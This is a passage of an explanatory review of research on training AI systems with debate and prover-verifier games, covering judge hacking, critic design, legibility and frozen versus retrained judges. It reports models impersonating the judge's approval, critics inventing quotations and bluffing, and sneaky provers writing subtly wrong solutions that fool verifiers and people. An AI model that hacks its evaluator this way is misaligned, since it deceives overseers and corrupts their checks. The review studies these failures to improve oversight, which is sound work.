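Without a critic, the reward kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell, and the coefficient declined steadily. With a critic, the coefficient stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy levelled off near its peak.

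| Source of reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 3 | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 4 | 74.7% |
| True answers | 1 | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and the control run. That percentage depends heavily on the single control run. It would have been 37% if that run had peaked one point higher, and 57% if it had peaked one point lower.

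The absence of a decline matters more than the extra two points, because the researchers used the true answers to find each peak. A designer without those answers could not tell when accuracy had started to fall, and would probably train the baseline well past its peak.

The researchers put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.87%, but they note that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. The estimate also pools runs with different settings. The baseline runs differed only in their random seed, while three of the debate runs had different word limits for the critic and the fourth had different instructions. If all seven runs had been equivalent, all four debate runs would have higher peaks than all three baseline runs one time in 35 by chance, so even that result would be weaker evidence than 99.87% suggests.

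The two groups also differed in training speed. To keep two-player training stable, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter, and only about half of each batch trained the proposer. The proposer therefore probably changed less in a debate run over the same number of steps, which may explain some of the delay in hacking. Slower training would not obviously raise the peak, though a lower learning rate can sometimes do so. A baseline trained at the lower rate would help separate these explanations.

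### What each side learned

The baseline had no critic, although the proposer's instructions warned that an opponent called Bob would scrutinise its solution. The proposer learned to add its own verdict, in the voice of the judge or of an opponent who had looked for mistakes and found none. These impersonations appeared in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all by 60%. The proposer also adopted an authoritative tone, relied on shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

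In one problem, a boss adds nine numbered letters to a pile during the day, one at a time and in order, and a secretary always types the letter on top. The secretary has typed letter 8 before lunch. The task is to count the possible orders of the letters typed after lunch. The proposer assumed that letter 9 always comes next, which gives one order for each subset of the first seven letters, or 2⁷ = 128. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or it may arrive later in the afternoon. Including those cases gives 704. The proposer also wrote that Bob could find no flaws and that the judge would find the logic easy to follow. The judge repeated the argument step by step and accepted it.

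With a real critic, the proposer still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed, but it did not develop the other habits. The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end. Some of its objections were sound. In one debate, it pointed out that the proposer had minimized an expression by assuming a variable could reach a value that it could not. Others were quibbles, such as whether a problem involved real or complex numbers. These quibbles won a few votes but seldom a majority.

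The win rate can hold steady while both sides improve at the same pace, so to check whether training had settled, the researchers matched each side against slightly earlier and later versions of its opponent. The critic seemed to stop improving after about a quarter of the training and the proposer after about 40%, with no clear sign that their strategies were cycling. We would expect this near an equilibrium, but the test can't establish that the pair had reached equilibrium because it would not reveal a better strategy that neither side had tried.

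### A weaker judge needs to hear the reply

The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its written assessment to fewer than 50 words. The critic responded by inventing quotations from the solution or falsely claiming that the proposer had misread the problem, and these bluffs easily swayed the judge. Even so, the verdicts stayed informative longer than they did without a critic, and longer still when the proposer could write a rebuttal.

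Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy with the weak judge to nearly that of ordinary debate with the standard judge. The correlation coefficient started lower but declined at a similar rate, and the researchers suggest that the rate of decline may matter more for accuracy than the level. In preliminary tests, adding a rebuttal did not help with the standard judge.

A reply should matter most to a judge who can't check an objection alone. Fluet and Lanzi's courtroom model gives a similar role to the questions a party's own lawyer asks after cross-examination. But the proposer's rebuttals went beyond correcting the record, using bold type, capital letters and accusations against the critic. Adding a rebuttal also cuts the share of training spent on the solution from about a half to a third, so slower training may again explain part of the difference.

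### Instructions lose to rewards

In another test, the researchers instructed the proposer to give a convincing wrong answer. At first it complied, sometimes clumsily, for example by writing in its solution that it was supposed to get the answer wrong. Training removed this behaviour, and accuracy climbed to about the same peak as with ordinary instructions. Debate again did better than the baseline.

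The researchers also tested the weak judge with a critic instructed to mislead. The critic invented mistakes, training did not correct this behavior, and the verdicts became less reliable. The proposer's peak accuracy was still roughly the same.

The proposer abandoned its dishonest instructions because right answers won more votes, but this does not show that debate favours honesty in general. The critic's usual instructions were to act as an honest broker and confirm correct solutions, and it abandoned them because attacking won more votes. It ended up behaving just like a critic instructed to make the strongest case against every solution. The test is also mild, as the researchers acknowledge, since a dishonest habit from earlier training might be harder to remove than an instruction.

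The researchers also froze the proposer and trained only the critic, this time using the true answers to determine its reward. When they rewarded the critic for correctly classifying solutions as right or wrong, it learned to do so reasonably well. When they rewarded it for leading the judge to the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. The model therefore learned to recognise wrong solutions more readily than it learned to explain the errors to this judge.

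The judge's verdicts may be too noisy for the critic to learn from, or the judge may change them too rarely, but the researchers tested neither explanation. A critic that has to persuade the judge of the truth must also defend correct solutions, which an ordinary critic never has to do. If the main problem is that the judge rarely changes its verdict, a more knowledgeable critic would not help much, and this may partly explain why debate levelled off below the control run.

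The emphasis on final answers creates another difficulty, because a solution can reach the right number through faulty reasoning and still be counted as correct. When the critic exposes a real flaw, the judge still has to decide whether the answer is right, and may have to solve the problem to find out, which is work that debate was supposed to spare the judge.

### When the critic can write as much as it likes

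The critics in the main experiment had a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words and lost reward in proportion to any excess. In the preliminary runs without a limit, critics won almost every debate by writing more, and the proposer's accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues give no figures for these runs, but they regard judge hacking as the probable default when current models train by debate without such restrictions.

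In the log-odds model, a bias towards length cancels when both sides use it fully. The proposer's solution had no word limit either, yet the bias did not cancel, so letting both sides write at length is evidently not enough when their roles differ. The critic also benefits from speaking last, and a longer solution may give it more steps to attack. The runs do not show how much of the critic's advantage came from length and how much from speaking last, because the word limit restrains both.

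To see what such an advantage does to training, let *g* be the critic's net gain in log-odds from all biases of this kind. The judge accepts a right solution with log-odds *s* − *g* and a wrong one with log-odds −*s* − *g*. With *s* = 1, the acceptance rates are:

| Critic's advantage *g* | Right solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 27% | 46 points |
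| 1.5 | 38% | 8% | 30 points |
| 3 | 12% | 2% | 10 points |
| 5 | 1.8% | 0.2% | 1.6 points |

Right solutions always earn more, so honesty remains the proposer's best strategy. But the difference in reward shrinks until eight votes are barely enough to detect it. The same happens if the advantage lies with the proposer. At *g* = −3, the judge accepts 98% of right solutions and 88% of wrong ones, again a difference of 10 points. A truth-independent error can therefore leave the equilibrium unchanged and still make it very hard to reach through training.

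In this model, learning stalls, but accuracy collapses only if there is some further cause. Pages of objections might make *s* negative. Since one model plays both roles, learning to write such objections might also damage its ability to solve problems, and the researchers mention such interference as a risk.

A word limit reduces *g*, but it may also reduce *s* by leaving the critic too little room to explain a subtle mistake. Peak accuracy was similar at all three limits, so 50 words were apparently enough for competition mathematics, though probably not for explaining what is wrong with a long research report. At 150 words, the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated, but accuracy held up.

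A designer can notice a large *g* without knowing any true answers, because one side will win nearly every debate. An even win rate doesn't show that the judge can tell right solutions from wrong ones. If *s* and *g* were both zero, the judge would accept half of the right solutions and half of the wrong ones, and each side would win half the debates.

### Better answers from a judge that rejects them

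The proposer can keep improving even when the critic is hacking the judge. Kenton and colleagues discuss a concurrent experiment with a similar design, in which a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model played both roles on easier mathematics problems. With a weak judge, training through debate raised the proposer's accuracy more than training with the judge alone, but less than training with the true answers. Meanwhile, the critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh language, and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. In a four-turn version, the critic often agreed with the solution at first and attacked it only in the last turn, when the proposer could no longer reply.

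The table above suggests how both can happen at once. Training compares several attempts at the same problem, so a right solution that wins 12% of the votes still gets reinforced if a wrong one wins 2%. The proposer does not need to win most debates, as long as being right noticeably improves its chances.

The experiment is weaker evidence for debate than it might seem from its accuracy curves. The main results came from a single random seed. The model could already solve most of the problems before training, and the researchers limited how much it could write. Kenton and colleagues think this limit was a way to make room for improvement, and they chose harder problems so that they would not need a limit.

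Whether the critic's dishonesty matters depends on which outputs the designer uses after training. Kenton and colleagues would use only the proposer's first answer. They compare the ideal critic to a defence lawyer who makes the strongest available case regardless of guilt, and they accept that it may lie. On this view, spurious objections are tolerable as long as right and wrong answers still earn usefully different rewards. But they found it discouraging that their own critics used capital letters and talked of catastrophic flaws, and they list this kind of hacking among the main problems to solve.

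### Why tricks spread to new problems

The control run scored much better on its training problems than on new ones. This gap was much smaller when the reward came from the judge, with or without a critic. Kenton and colleagues then repeated the baseline and the control run with a fifth of the training problems. The gap widened greatly in the control run but only slightly in the baseline. They conclude that learning to convince a judge generalises more easily than learning to solve mathematics problems.

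Their explanation is that many of a judge's weaknesses are the same on every question. Any solution can include a remark that the judge is convinced, so each problem where the remark wins votes strengthens the same habit. The insight that letter 9 might already be gone, by contrast, helps only with the typing problem and a few others like it. If a trick works on 300 of 1,000 training problems and a piece of mathematics works on five, training will reinforce the trick on 60 times as many problems. A small number of problems that reward the trick could then affect the model's behaviour on all of them. This also fits Yue and Vance's finding that a judge's mistake about one fact affected only that question, while a bias against a whole category spread to other questions.

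Memorising may account for part of the gap. A model rewarded for matching the true answers can memorise the ones it has seen, which raises its score on the training problems but not on new ones. The researchers say they do not yet understand why the gap is larger in the control run.

The critic can learn general tricks just as easily, since it can claim that any solution contains a fatal error. That may help explain why an unrestricted critic came to dominate so quickly. But a proposer's general trick is also easier to counter, because a critic that has learned to point it out on one problem can do so on the next.

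### Does the critic have to learn?

If an untrained critic worked as well as a trained one, designers could avoid training a second player to exploit the judge. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, studied this without training any models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each problem, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker model then estimated the probability that the solution was right. The group simulated training the proposer by choosing the best-scoring of several solutions, and training the critic by choosing the most damaging of several critiques.

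The effect of this selection follows from a formula. Rank *N* solutions from 1, the lowest score, to *N*, the highest, and draw *n* of them at random with replacement. The chance that the best one drawn has rank *k* is

(*k*/*N*)*ⁿ* − ((*k* − 1)/*N*)*ⁿ*.

With 50 solutions and 10 draws, the top solution has an 18% chance of being drawn. The researchers can therefore vary the strength of selection on each side separately without generating more text. When a critic takes part, they rank the solutions by each one's average score after the critic has chosen its critique.

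The main experiment used 28 problems that Sonnet usually failed. On programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone raised the proposer's win rate but lowered its accuracy. Adding an ordinary critique reversed the drop in accuracy, and a rebuttal helped further. On visual puzzles, selecting by the judge's score alone raised accuracy by about 20 points. On formal proofs, a critique helped but a rebuttal hurt. Choosing the most damaging critiques made no clear difference to accuracy in any of the three areas.

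Arcadia Alignment does not treat this as conclusive. Stronger selection makes the estimates noisier, and a trained critic may become useful only once the proposer has learned to beat an ordinary one. A follow-up analysis found that averaging the judge's scores over several ordinary critiques helped a lot, while picking the most damaging critique added little, except on programming problems with rebuttals. Much of the benefit of extra critiques may therefore come from a steadier score rather than from opposition.

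In one programming problem, the program used a formula for the average number of random moves needed to visit every point of a tree. After an ordinary critique, the judge still gave the program a 59% chance of being right. The most damaging critique tested a tree with a centre and two branches, where the formula gives 6, and claimed that the correct figure was 4. The judge's probability fell to zero. The program was indeed wrong, but the correct figure is 5, because from the centre it takes one move to reach the first end and an average of four more to reach the other.

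In preliminary training runs by Kenton and colleagues, a proposer facing a frozen critic did about as well as one with no critic, or worse. They concluded that the critic has to learn alongside the proposer. The two groups therefore disagree about whether an untrained critic helps, as well as about the value of training it, because in Arcadia Alignment's experiment an untrained critic was often clearly better than none.

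The results may disagree because the experiments optimized the proposer to different degrees. Selection can only pick from what a model already writes, one problem at a time, and Arcadia Alignment notes that its method can't show whether a trick would carry over to other problems. Training can make a rare remark appear in almost every solution. For the proposer, a frozen critic and a frozen judge together amount to a better fixed judge, and the experiments with a single model suggest that a better judge delays hacking without preventing it.

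Suppose the judge accepts a wrong answer 90% of the time when the critic overlooks the debater's trick and 10% of the time when the critic points it out. If the critic is frozen and notices the trick in one debate out of five, the trick succeeds 74% of the time, however long training continues. A critic that is also being trained receives an average reward of 0.9 for pointing out the trick and 0.1 for overlooking it, so training strongly rewards learning to notice it.

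This would explain why a frozen critic's benefit might fade, but not why the Google DeepMind runs showed no benefit. The critics, judges and tasks also differed, and the DeepMind researchers report no figures for the frozen critics. Measuring a proposer's accuracy throughout a long training run against a frozen critic would show whether the benefit appears early and then disappears.

An opponent also has to argue against the other side's answer. When Kenton and colleagues showed the judge two solutions to the same problem and rewarded the one it preferred, hacking came sooner than in the baseline. The two solutions competed for the same reward, but neither included any criticism of the other.

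## Sneaky provers and verifiers that are trained along with them

In Kenton and colleagues' debates, both debaters learned to persuade a fixed judge. In a prover–verifier game, the judge, called the verifier, learns too. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced the game for yes-or-no questions. The verifier is rewarded for answering correctly, and a single prover is rewarded when the verifier says yes, whether or not yes is the correct answer. The two therefore cooperate on true claims and compete on false ones. A good verifier is complete, meaning some prover can convince it of every true claim, and sound, meaning no prover can convince it of a false one.

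### Why the verifier should commit first

Anil and colleagues analyse an example that works like a card game. A hidden card is equally likely to be red or black, and the prover wants the verifier to say red. The prover can show the card or keep it face down, but can't make a black card look red.

If the verifier commits to a rule first, it should say red only when it sees a red card. The prover then does best to show every red card, so the verifier is never wrong. The verifier assumes that a hidden card isn't red, much as a sceptical buyer assumes the worst when a seller says nothing about a product's quality.

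If the prover commits first, the verifier learns nothing. Suppose the verifier states a probability *p* that the card is red, and the prover loses −log₂ *p* points. A prover who always hides the card leaves the verifier at 50% and loses 1 point per card. A prover who reveals enough for the verifier to say 90% for red cards and 10% for black ones loses 1.74 points on average, because the loss on black cards is so large, so the prover hides every card. This result depends on the scoring rule, since a prover who earned *p* points would average 0.5 either way and have no reason to prefer hiding.

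If both choose at once, the good pair of rules is a Nash equilibrium, but there is also a bad one. In the bad equilibrium, the prover always hides the card and the verifier ignores whatever the prover shows, so neither gains by changing alone. Anil and colleagues prove that every equilibrium is sound and complete if the verifier commits first, before either player sees the question. (A verifier that already knew the question could choose a rule that gave the right answer without any proof.)

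The proof assumes that a perfect verifier is available. Suppose instead that the verifier can't tell valid uses of some kind of step from invalid ones. If it anticipates the prover's reply, it may do best to reject every proof that contains the step, but then it also rejects true claims that can't be proved without it. Committing first can turn false acceptances into false rejections, but it doesn't help the verifier tell valid uses of the step from invalid ones.

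Anil and colleagues tested the game on small images that each contained a plus sign in one of two colours. The verifier could look at only part of the image, and the prover told it where to look. The prover learned to send the position of the plus if it had the right colour. Otherwise, it sent the position of the most convincing patch, and the verifier learned to reject that patch.

The verifier could reach high accuracy during training without really checking claims, by relying on a "tell", a habit that gives away the prover's false claims. To test for this, the researchers froze the verifier and kept training the prover, and also optimised messages directly to fool the verifier. It still rejected all or nearly all false claims, while a verifier trained with a fully cooperative prover rejected none. These were the best results from four training runs with very small networks, and the researchers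 note that their search may have missed convincing lies.

### Helpful and sneaky provers

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, applied the idea to language models. They wanted solutions that are legible, meaning easy for a reader to check. They used models from the GPT-4 family and school mathematics problems with known numerical answers, and trained the prover and verifier on separate halves of the problems. Each round had four steps:

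1. The researchers collected equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, at first from the starting prover and later also from the provers of earlier rounds.
2. They trained a fresh copy of the verifier to give correct solutions higher scores than incorrect ones.
3. They trained a fresh copy of the prover by reinforcement learning against that verifier. Its instructions randomly assigned it a helpful role, which rewards convincing correct solutions, or a sneaky role, which rewards convincing incorrect ones.
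4. They added the new prover's solutions to the collection and began the next round.

Within each round, the verifier is a frozen judge, and the prover learns its weaknesses. The next verifier then learns from what the prover found.

Training uses the true answers to balance the collection, to determine which solutions the verifier should prefer, and to check whether a prover's solution fits its role. Without them, a sneaky prover would get the same reward for a convincing correct solution as for a convincing incorrect one.

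Kirchner and colleagues compared two reward rules. In the table, *V* is the verifier's score for a solution, and *V*′ is that score minus the average score for the batch of solutions the prover wrote for the same problem in the same role. A solution fits its role if it is correct and the prover is helpful, or if it is incorrect and the prover is sneaky.

| Solution | Signed relative convincingness | Correctness-gated convincingness |
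|---|---|---|
| Fits the role, above-average score | *V*′ | *V* |
| Fits the role, average score or below | −1 | *V* |
| Doesn't fit the role, above-average score | −*V*′ | −2 |
| Doesn't fit the role, average score or below | −1 | −2 |

Suppose a helpful prover writes a wrong solution that scores 0.5 above average and a right one that scores 0.4 below average. The signed rule gives the wrong solution −0.5 and the right one −1, so it favours the wrong solution. The gated rule gives the wrong solution −2, which is lower than practically any score the verifier gives, so it almost always favours the right one.

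The signed rule worked better in practice, although it breaks a condition of Kirchner and colleagues' theorem about the game. Under the gated rule, the two roles soon developed different styles, and a small classifier could tell them apart throughout training, so a verifier could do well by recognising the style instead of checking the mathematics. Under the signed rule, the classifier was almost perfect by the end of the first round but close to chance throughout the last. The researchers suspect this is why the signed rule produced better verifiers.

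### How hard the verifier became to fool

The verifier in the main experiment used about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. Training went much the same with larger verifiers, up to about a sixtieth of the prover's compute. With a verifier that used a ten-thousandth, training became unstable, and in one case the prover gave a father's age in dollars. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust, perhaps because the prover could predict its mistakes too easily. But the researchers had tuned one important setting, the mix of old and new solutions, only for the thousandth-size verifier, which may have put the others at a disadvantage.

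To test robustness, Kirchner and colleagues trained new provers solely to fool the finished verifiers. They used the two rewards in the table and a third that was the verifier's score alone. The attacks generally took longer to succeed as the five rounds went on. After the first round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 training steps against a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's compute. Two of the three kinds of attack worked until round 4 against the verifier with a thousandth of the prover's compute.

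In another variant, the prover had no role and was rewarded only for the verifier's score, like a single model trained against a fixed judge. Each round continued until the prover's accuracy fell below 20%, and the next verifier was trained on the prover's right and wrong solutions from that round. Accuracy usually took longer to collapse in later rounds, so retraining a judge on labelled examples can delay judge hacking even without a sneaky role. But the verifiers from this variant only sometimes became more resistant to the role-based attacks.

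### What people could check in 45 seconds

In the main human trial, 75 contractors made 15,983 judgements, with 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct. Over the rounds, they became faster and more accurate on the helpful prover's solutions, and ended up about as accurate as on the starting model's solutions. They did worse on solutions from a model trained only to get the right answer. OpenAI's research summary, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), reports nearly twice as many errors on those solutions as on less optimised ones. That model had learned to solve each problem in several ways, and its writing eventually became largely unintelligible.

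The trial left out problems whose sampled solutions were all correct or all incorrect, about a third of the problems in each round. It therefore doesn't show how well people can check solutions to problems that the prover always gets wrong, where checking is most needed.

In a pilot study with 10 contractors, who had a minute per solution, human accuracy on the sneaky prover's solutions fell over the rounds. Kirchner and colleagues warn that this result may be flawed. The contractors saw the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue could also have lowered their accuracy. If practice raised it instead, the real decline was larger than the one measured.

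The lies changed in a way that would make them harder to spot. Early ones often contained several obvious mistakes. In a problem about three exams, a first-round solution added 45 and 90 to get 110, converted 3 hours to 150 minutes, and subtracted 110 from 150 to get 33. A round 3 solution to a problem about painting rooms made only one mistake, calculating 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875. As a result, the painters bought four cans instead of three and each paid $100 instead of $75. Not every later lie was subtle, though. Another round 3 solution used 11 as the number of days in November.

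GPT-4 rated separate parts of the sneaky solutions. The average rating rose over the rounds, but the lowest rating in each solution stayed very low, so a stronger model could still find the flaw. If people used the retrained verifier as a filter, they would probably see fewer false solutions, but the ones that got through would be harder to catch.

### The accuracy cost of legibility

Training for legibility lowered the prover's accuracy, an effect that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the 2024 prover was 60% accurate, compared with 80% for the model trained only for correct answers. OpenAI says the method kept half of the improvement from correctness training, which would mean the starting model was about 40% accurate.

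One likely cause is that the model had to use the same text to find the answer and prove it. It may need to try several approaches before it finds one that works, but a reader only needs the successful one. Kirchner and colleagues suggested having a second model rewrite the solution.

Kim and Lee did this with a solver and a translator. They trained the solver to get the right answer, then froze it. A faithful translator rewrites the solver's solution so that the verifier can check it, and must keep the solver's answer. A sneaky translator has the right answer but writes a convincing case for a wrong one. If the solver was wrong, the faithful translator is penalised for being more convincing than average, so training the translator also requires true answers.

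Kim and Lee used Llama-2-7b-chat for the solver and translators, and the smaller Qwen2-1.5B for the verifier. They tested accuracy on 1,024 school mathematics problems:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover–verifier training | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so almost all of the loss of accuracy disappeared. The comparison with ordinary training is less certain, because the prover trained that way could not reason before writing its proof. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this could be another main cause of its low score.

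They also ran no human trials, so they can't say how much easier the translations are to check. The translator keeps the solver's answer even when it is wrong, so about 43% of the translations are arguments for a wrong answer. The translator is useful to an overseer only if those arguments are easy to reject. Even a correct and readable proof doesn't show how the solver reached its answer.

### Verifiers that can ask questions

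In the original game, the prover sends one message and the verifier decides. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) shows that this limits the game to problems in NP, the class in which every yes answer has a short proof that is easy to check. A verifier that can ask questions over many rounds can settle any problem in PSPACE, as debate can. If it can question two provers separately, it can settle any problem in NEXP, a class that contains PSPACE and is probably larger.

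The guarantee for a verifier that commits first also depends on restrictive assumptions about the players' strategies. Hammond and Adam-Day prove that without those assumptions, an equilibrium need not be a valid proof system, or vice versa. Their version makes the two equivalent again by scoring players on the verifier's worst case instead of its average, since a prover can seek out the rare false claim that a verifier always accepts.

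Hammond and Adam-Day trained several versions of the game to check Python programs, with GPT-4o as the prover and GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. Half of the programs contained a small inserted bug. After eight rounds, verifiers that could question one or two provers were about 11% more accurate than a verifier trained alone. Debate and the original one-message game improved accuracy less. The researchers also counted the programs that a verifier misjudged on all ten attempts, which is a fairly direct measure of systematic error. Verifiers that questioned two provers separately had the fewest such programs.

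Part of the 11% may reflect a weak baseline. Training used only exchanges in which the verifier had answered correctly, which made both the verifier trained alone and the one judging debates increasingly likely to reject programs. When the researchers replaced some of the verifier's answers with the true labels, the verifier trained alone became much more accurate on average. The number of programs misjudged in all ten attempts also fell for every version, especially for debate.

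### Frozen and co-trained judges

A prover can keep exploiting a frozen judge's flaw until training ends, but a co-trained judge can learn to reject the trick. The results of Kirchner and colleagues suggest that this makes new tricks harder to find. The benefit may not last after training, because the final verifier becomes a frozen judge for any later, stronger prover.

The verifier can learn this only if the labels are right. Suppose the answer key marks some kind of false solution as correct. The helpful prover then earns reward for writing such solutions, and the verifier learns to accept them. The sneaky prover has no reason to write them, because its role is to write solutions that are marked incorrect. The game therefore reinforces the error, and no player gains by exposing it. Kirchner and colleagues' labels are open to this kind of error because their grader, like Kenton and colleagues',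 compares only final answers and so can pass faulty reasoning.

A co-trained judge also learns only from the lies in its training data. In each round, the sneaky prover starts from the same model and searches for a limited time, so it may repeatedly miss a trick that another prover would find. Older lies can also become so rare in the data that the verifier stops rejecting them. Kim and Lee give each round twice the weight of the one before, so the starting models' solutions make up only a seventh of the third verifier's training data.

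The verifier's judgments may also diverge from those of the people it stands in for. Kirchner and colleagues train the verifier to predict whether a solution is correct, and that objective doesn't require it to accept only solutions a person could follow. In their main experiment, solutions that were easier for the verifier to check were also easier for people to check. But in the variant without roles, the verifier became harder to fool while people's accuracy did not change significantly, though this evidence comes from the same flawed pilot.

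A frozen judge gives the same solution the same score at every stage of training, so designers can compare stages and study the judge's known flaws. When the judge changes, a higher reward may mean that the prover has improved or that the judge now scores the same work higher. But even if a judge trained to imitate people is frozen, its scores may stop matching theirs, because training can lead the prover to solutions unlike those the judge learned from.

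Freezing the verifier is clearly better when the designer can write down a sound check. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024) describes models trained to prove to a simple, fixed algorithm that they have found the greatest common divisor of two numbers. To prove that 6 is the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30, a model can show that 6 divides both and that 6 = 3 × 30 − 84. The equation implies that any common divisor of 84 and 30 also divides 6, so none is larger than 6. A verifier that checks these facts has no flaw for the prover to exploit. With one training method, a model proved its answer 60.3% of the time, and a version of the method with annotated examples raised this to 96.7%.

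### Choosing a judge without labels

Most questions for which people would want an oversight game have neither a sound way to check answers nor reliable labels. The existing experiments don't show whether a frozen or a retrained judge is better for these questions. Kenton and colleagues' debate training used a frozen judge and no labels, while Kirchner and colleagues retrained their judge and used labels throughout.

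A direct test would use questions with known answers but hide those answers from training. Researchers would start two runs with the same prover and judge, then freeze the judge in only one of them. They would update the other judge using signals that don't require labels, such as agreement between repeated solutions or people's verdicts after a debate. They would then use the hidden answers to check which prover was more accurate and which judge accepted fewer lies from newly trained attackers.

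The choice of signal would probably matter a great deal. If eight of a prover's ten solutions make the same mistake, a judge updated on their agreement will learn to accept it. A judge updated on human verdicts can also learn a misconception that people share. Either way, the frozen judge might do better because it doesn't learn the new error.

Researchers could also train the judge with labels in some subjects and test it in others. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that legibility might carry over across subjects, but they used only one dataset. If a retrained judge resisted attacks better than a frozen one in subjects where it had no training labels, that would be a strong reason to retrain.

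For questions without an answer key, the evidence would have to come from slow, careful review by experts. They should examine the solutions that each judge scores highest at the end of training, since a successful trick would appear there. As with random checks on a single prover, a few hundred solutions would probably be enough to expose a mistake found in 1% of them, if the experts could recognise it.

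Experts could also settle disagreements between the retrained judge and ordinary human judges. Disagreement alone doesn't show that the judge has drifted, because it may have learned to catch mistakes that people miss. If experts usually sided with the judge, that would favour retraining. If they usually sided with the people, freezing the original judge would be safer, provided that the original agreed with the experts more often than the retrained judge did on the same solutions.
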